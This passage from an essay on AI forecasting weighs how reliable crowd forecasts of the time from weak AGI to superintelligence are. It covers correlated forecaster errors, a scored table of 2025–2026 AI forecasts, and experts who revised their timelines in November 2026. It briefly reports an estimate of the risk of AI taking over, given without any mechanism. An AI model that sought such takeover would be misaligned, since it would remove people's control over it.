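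This comparison is rough, because the difference between two medians is not the median difference, and about 1,900 people answered the question about general AI, compared with 357 for the question about the gap. But it suggests that many people who answered the gap question have not revisited their answers. They have little reason to, since the question is not scheduled to resolve until 2200.

Forecasters also estimated the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions but doesn't have to act in the world, in a question listed beside the one by casens. In October 2025 the median was 22 months, about ten months shorter than the median for a full superintelligence, which makes sense if acting in the world adds difficulty. Oddly, the upper quartile for the oracle was 159 months, longer than the 135 months for a full superintelligence. With a few hundred forecasters,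 differences of a year or two are probably noise.

### How many independent opinions there are

Averaging forecasts reduces error only if people make different mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.1, averaging 357 forecasts is about as informative as averaging ten independent ones, and if it is 0.5, about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of the gap, but it is probably high, because people who follow the subject look at the same graphs from METR and Epoch AI, read the same few takeoff models, and have no earlier crossing of the gap to learn from. A median of 28 months from several hundred people may therefore be little better than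 the opinion of a few well-informed people.

### The record on shorter forecasts

Nobody can score forecasts of the gap yet, but forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two have a record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own answers as a member of the LEAP panel:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
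|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
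| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was further off. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

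The 2054 estimate came from a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the largest to that date. The question concerned problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these less than two years after the survey, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he thought coming up with new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

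Some forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, but most people correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

He says he made these errors because in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then followed the new trend. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

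These errors are only indirect evidence about the gap. Suppose that in 2026 someone expects the weak system in 2030 and the strong one in 2036. If AI is two years further along than they thought, both dates move two years earlier and the gap is still six years. If AI is advancing twice as fast as they thought and continues to do so, the dates become 2028 and 2031, and the gap is three years. Either mistake could explain why benchmark scores were higher than predicted. Todd's explanation points to underestimating the speed of progress, which would be a reason to expect a shorter gap.

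The forecasting record covers only the kinds of progress that forecasters chose to measure, such as mathematics and programming, most of which a computer can check, and revenue, which depends on what customers buy. The last part of the gap between weak and strong systems may depend on skills that are harder to test. A forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath could still be right about how quickly those skills will improve.

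Forecasts about such skills are also harder to score. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra revisited ten qualitative predictions she had made in January. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI-proved theorems, she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely. Forecasters could similarly struggle to agree on when AI has surpassed the best humans at everything.

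### Who changed their minds in November 2026

Christiano's change of view is the most striking, because for years he was the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. He put the risk of AI taking over during that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and much higher than 10% if companies continue at full speed. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

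In 2018 he also put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three, but the new figure is a much stronger claim because it covers only the next year. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and quickly transformed the economy, world output would not have time to complete a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast by his test. A fast takeoff could also begin later, so his total probability of one should be higher than one in three.

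Christiano doesn't seem to have adopted Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden jump. He describes companies automating more and more of AI development, which gives them more and better research labour. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. METR's evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, well before superintelligence, also fits Christiano's old argument that mediocre AI researchers would come before great ones. The change is that he now thinks little time might separate the two.

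Within days, several other people also came to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project shifted its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. The mathematician Olle Häggström already expected faster progress, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview led him to expect it to be faster still. Patel, the interviewer, had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

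These changes of mind are far from independent. Häggström cites Christiano, and Christiano discussed METR's finding in his interview. Three or four well-known people revised their forecasts within a fortnight, but they may have been responding to little more than one new piece of evidence about one company. Mowshowitz thinks much of that evidence should not have been news, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development. He suggests that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier.

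Most of the revisions also concern when AI will automate AI research, which is only partway between weak and strong systems. Davidson greatly changed his view of when this will happen, because AI is closer to full automation than he had thought and is approaching it faster. He changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating.

### Who did not

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, large enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher number. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%.

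Erdil predicted that AI in 2027 would be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040. If today's AI is close to the weak end of the gap, that date implies that crossing the gap will take well over a decade. Kokotajlo replied that present weaknesses will disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research, and Forethought makes a similar argument about the shortage of data. Kokotajlo's reply assumes the rapid acceleration that Erdil doubts.

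Tadepalli also argues that if having the best internal AI systems for research were already decisive, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic, since its internal models were presumably weaker. Instead, its latest Gemini models have caught up with those companies' models on many benchmarks. Tadepalli grants that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models. A company that is behind can also copy methods that its rivals have already shown to work, so its catching up is weak evidence about how much AI is speeding up the leaders.

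Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that nearly everyone who revises their forecast moves it to an earlier date. A less worrying explanation may be that they are correcting past errors, since nearly all the forecasts Todd scored were too slow.
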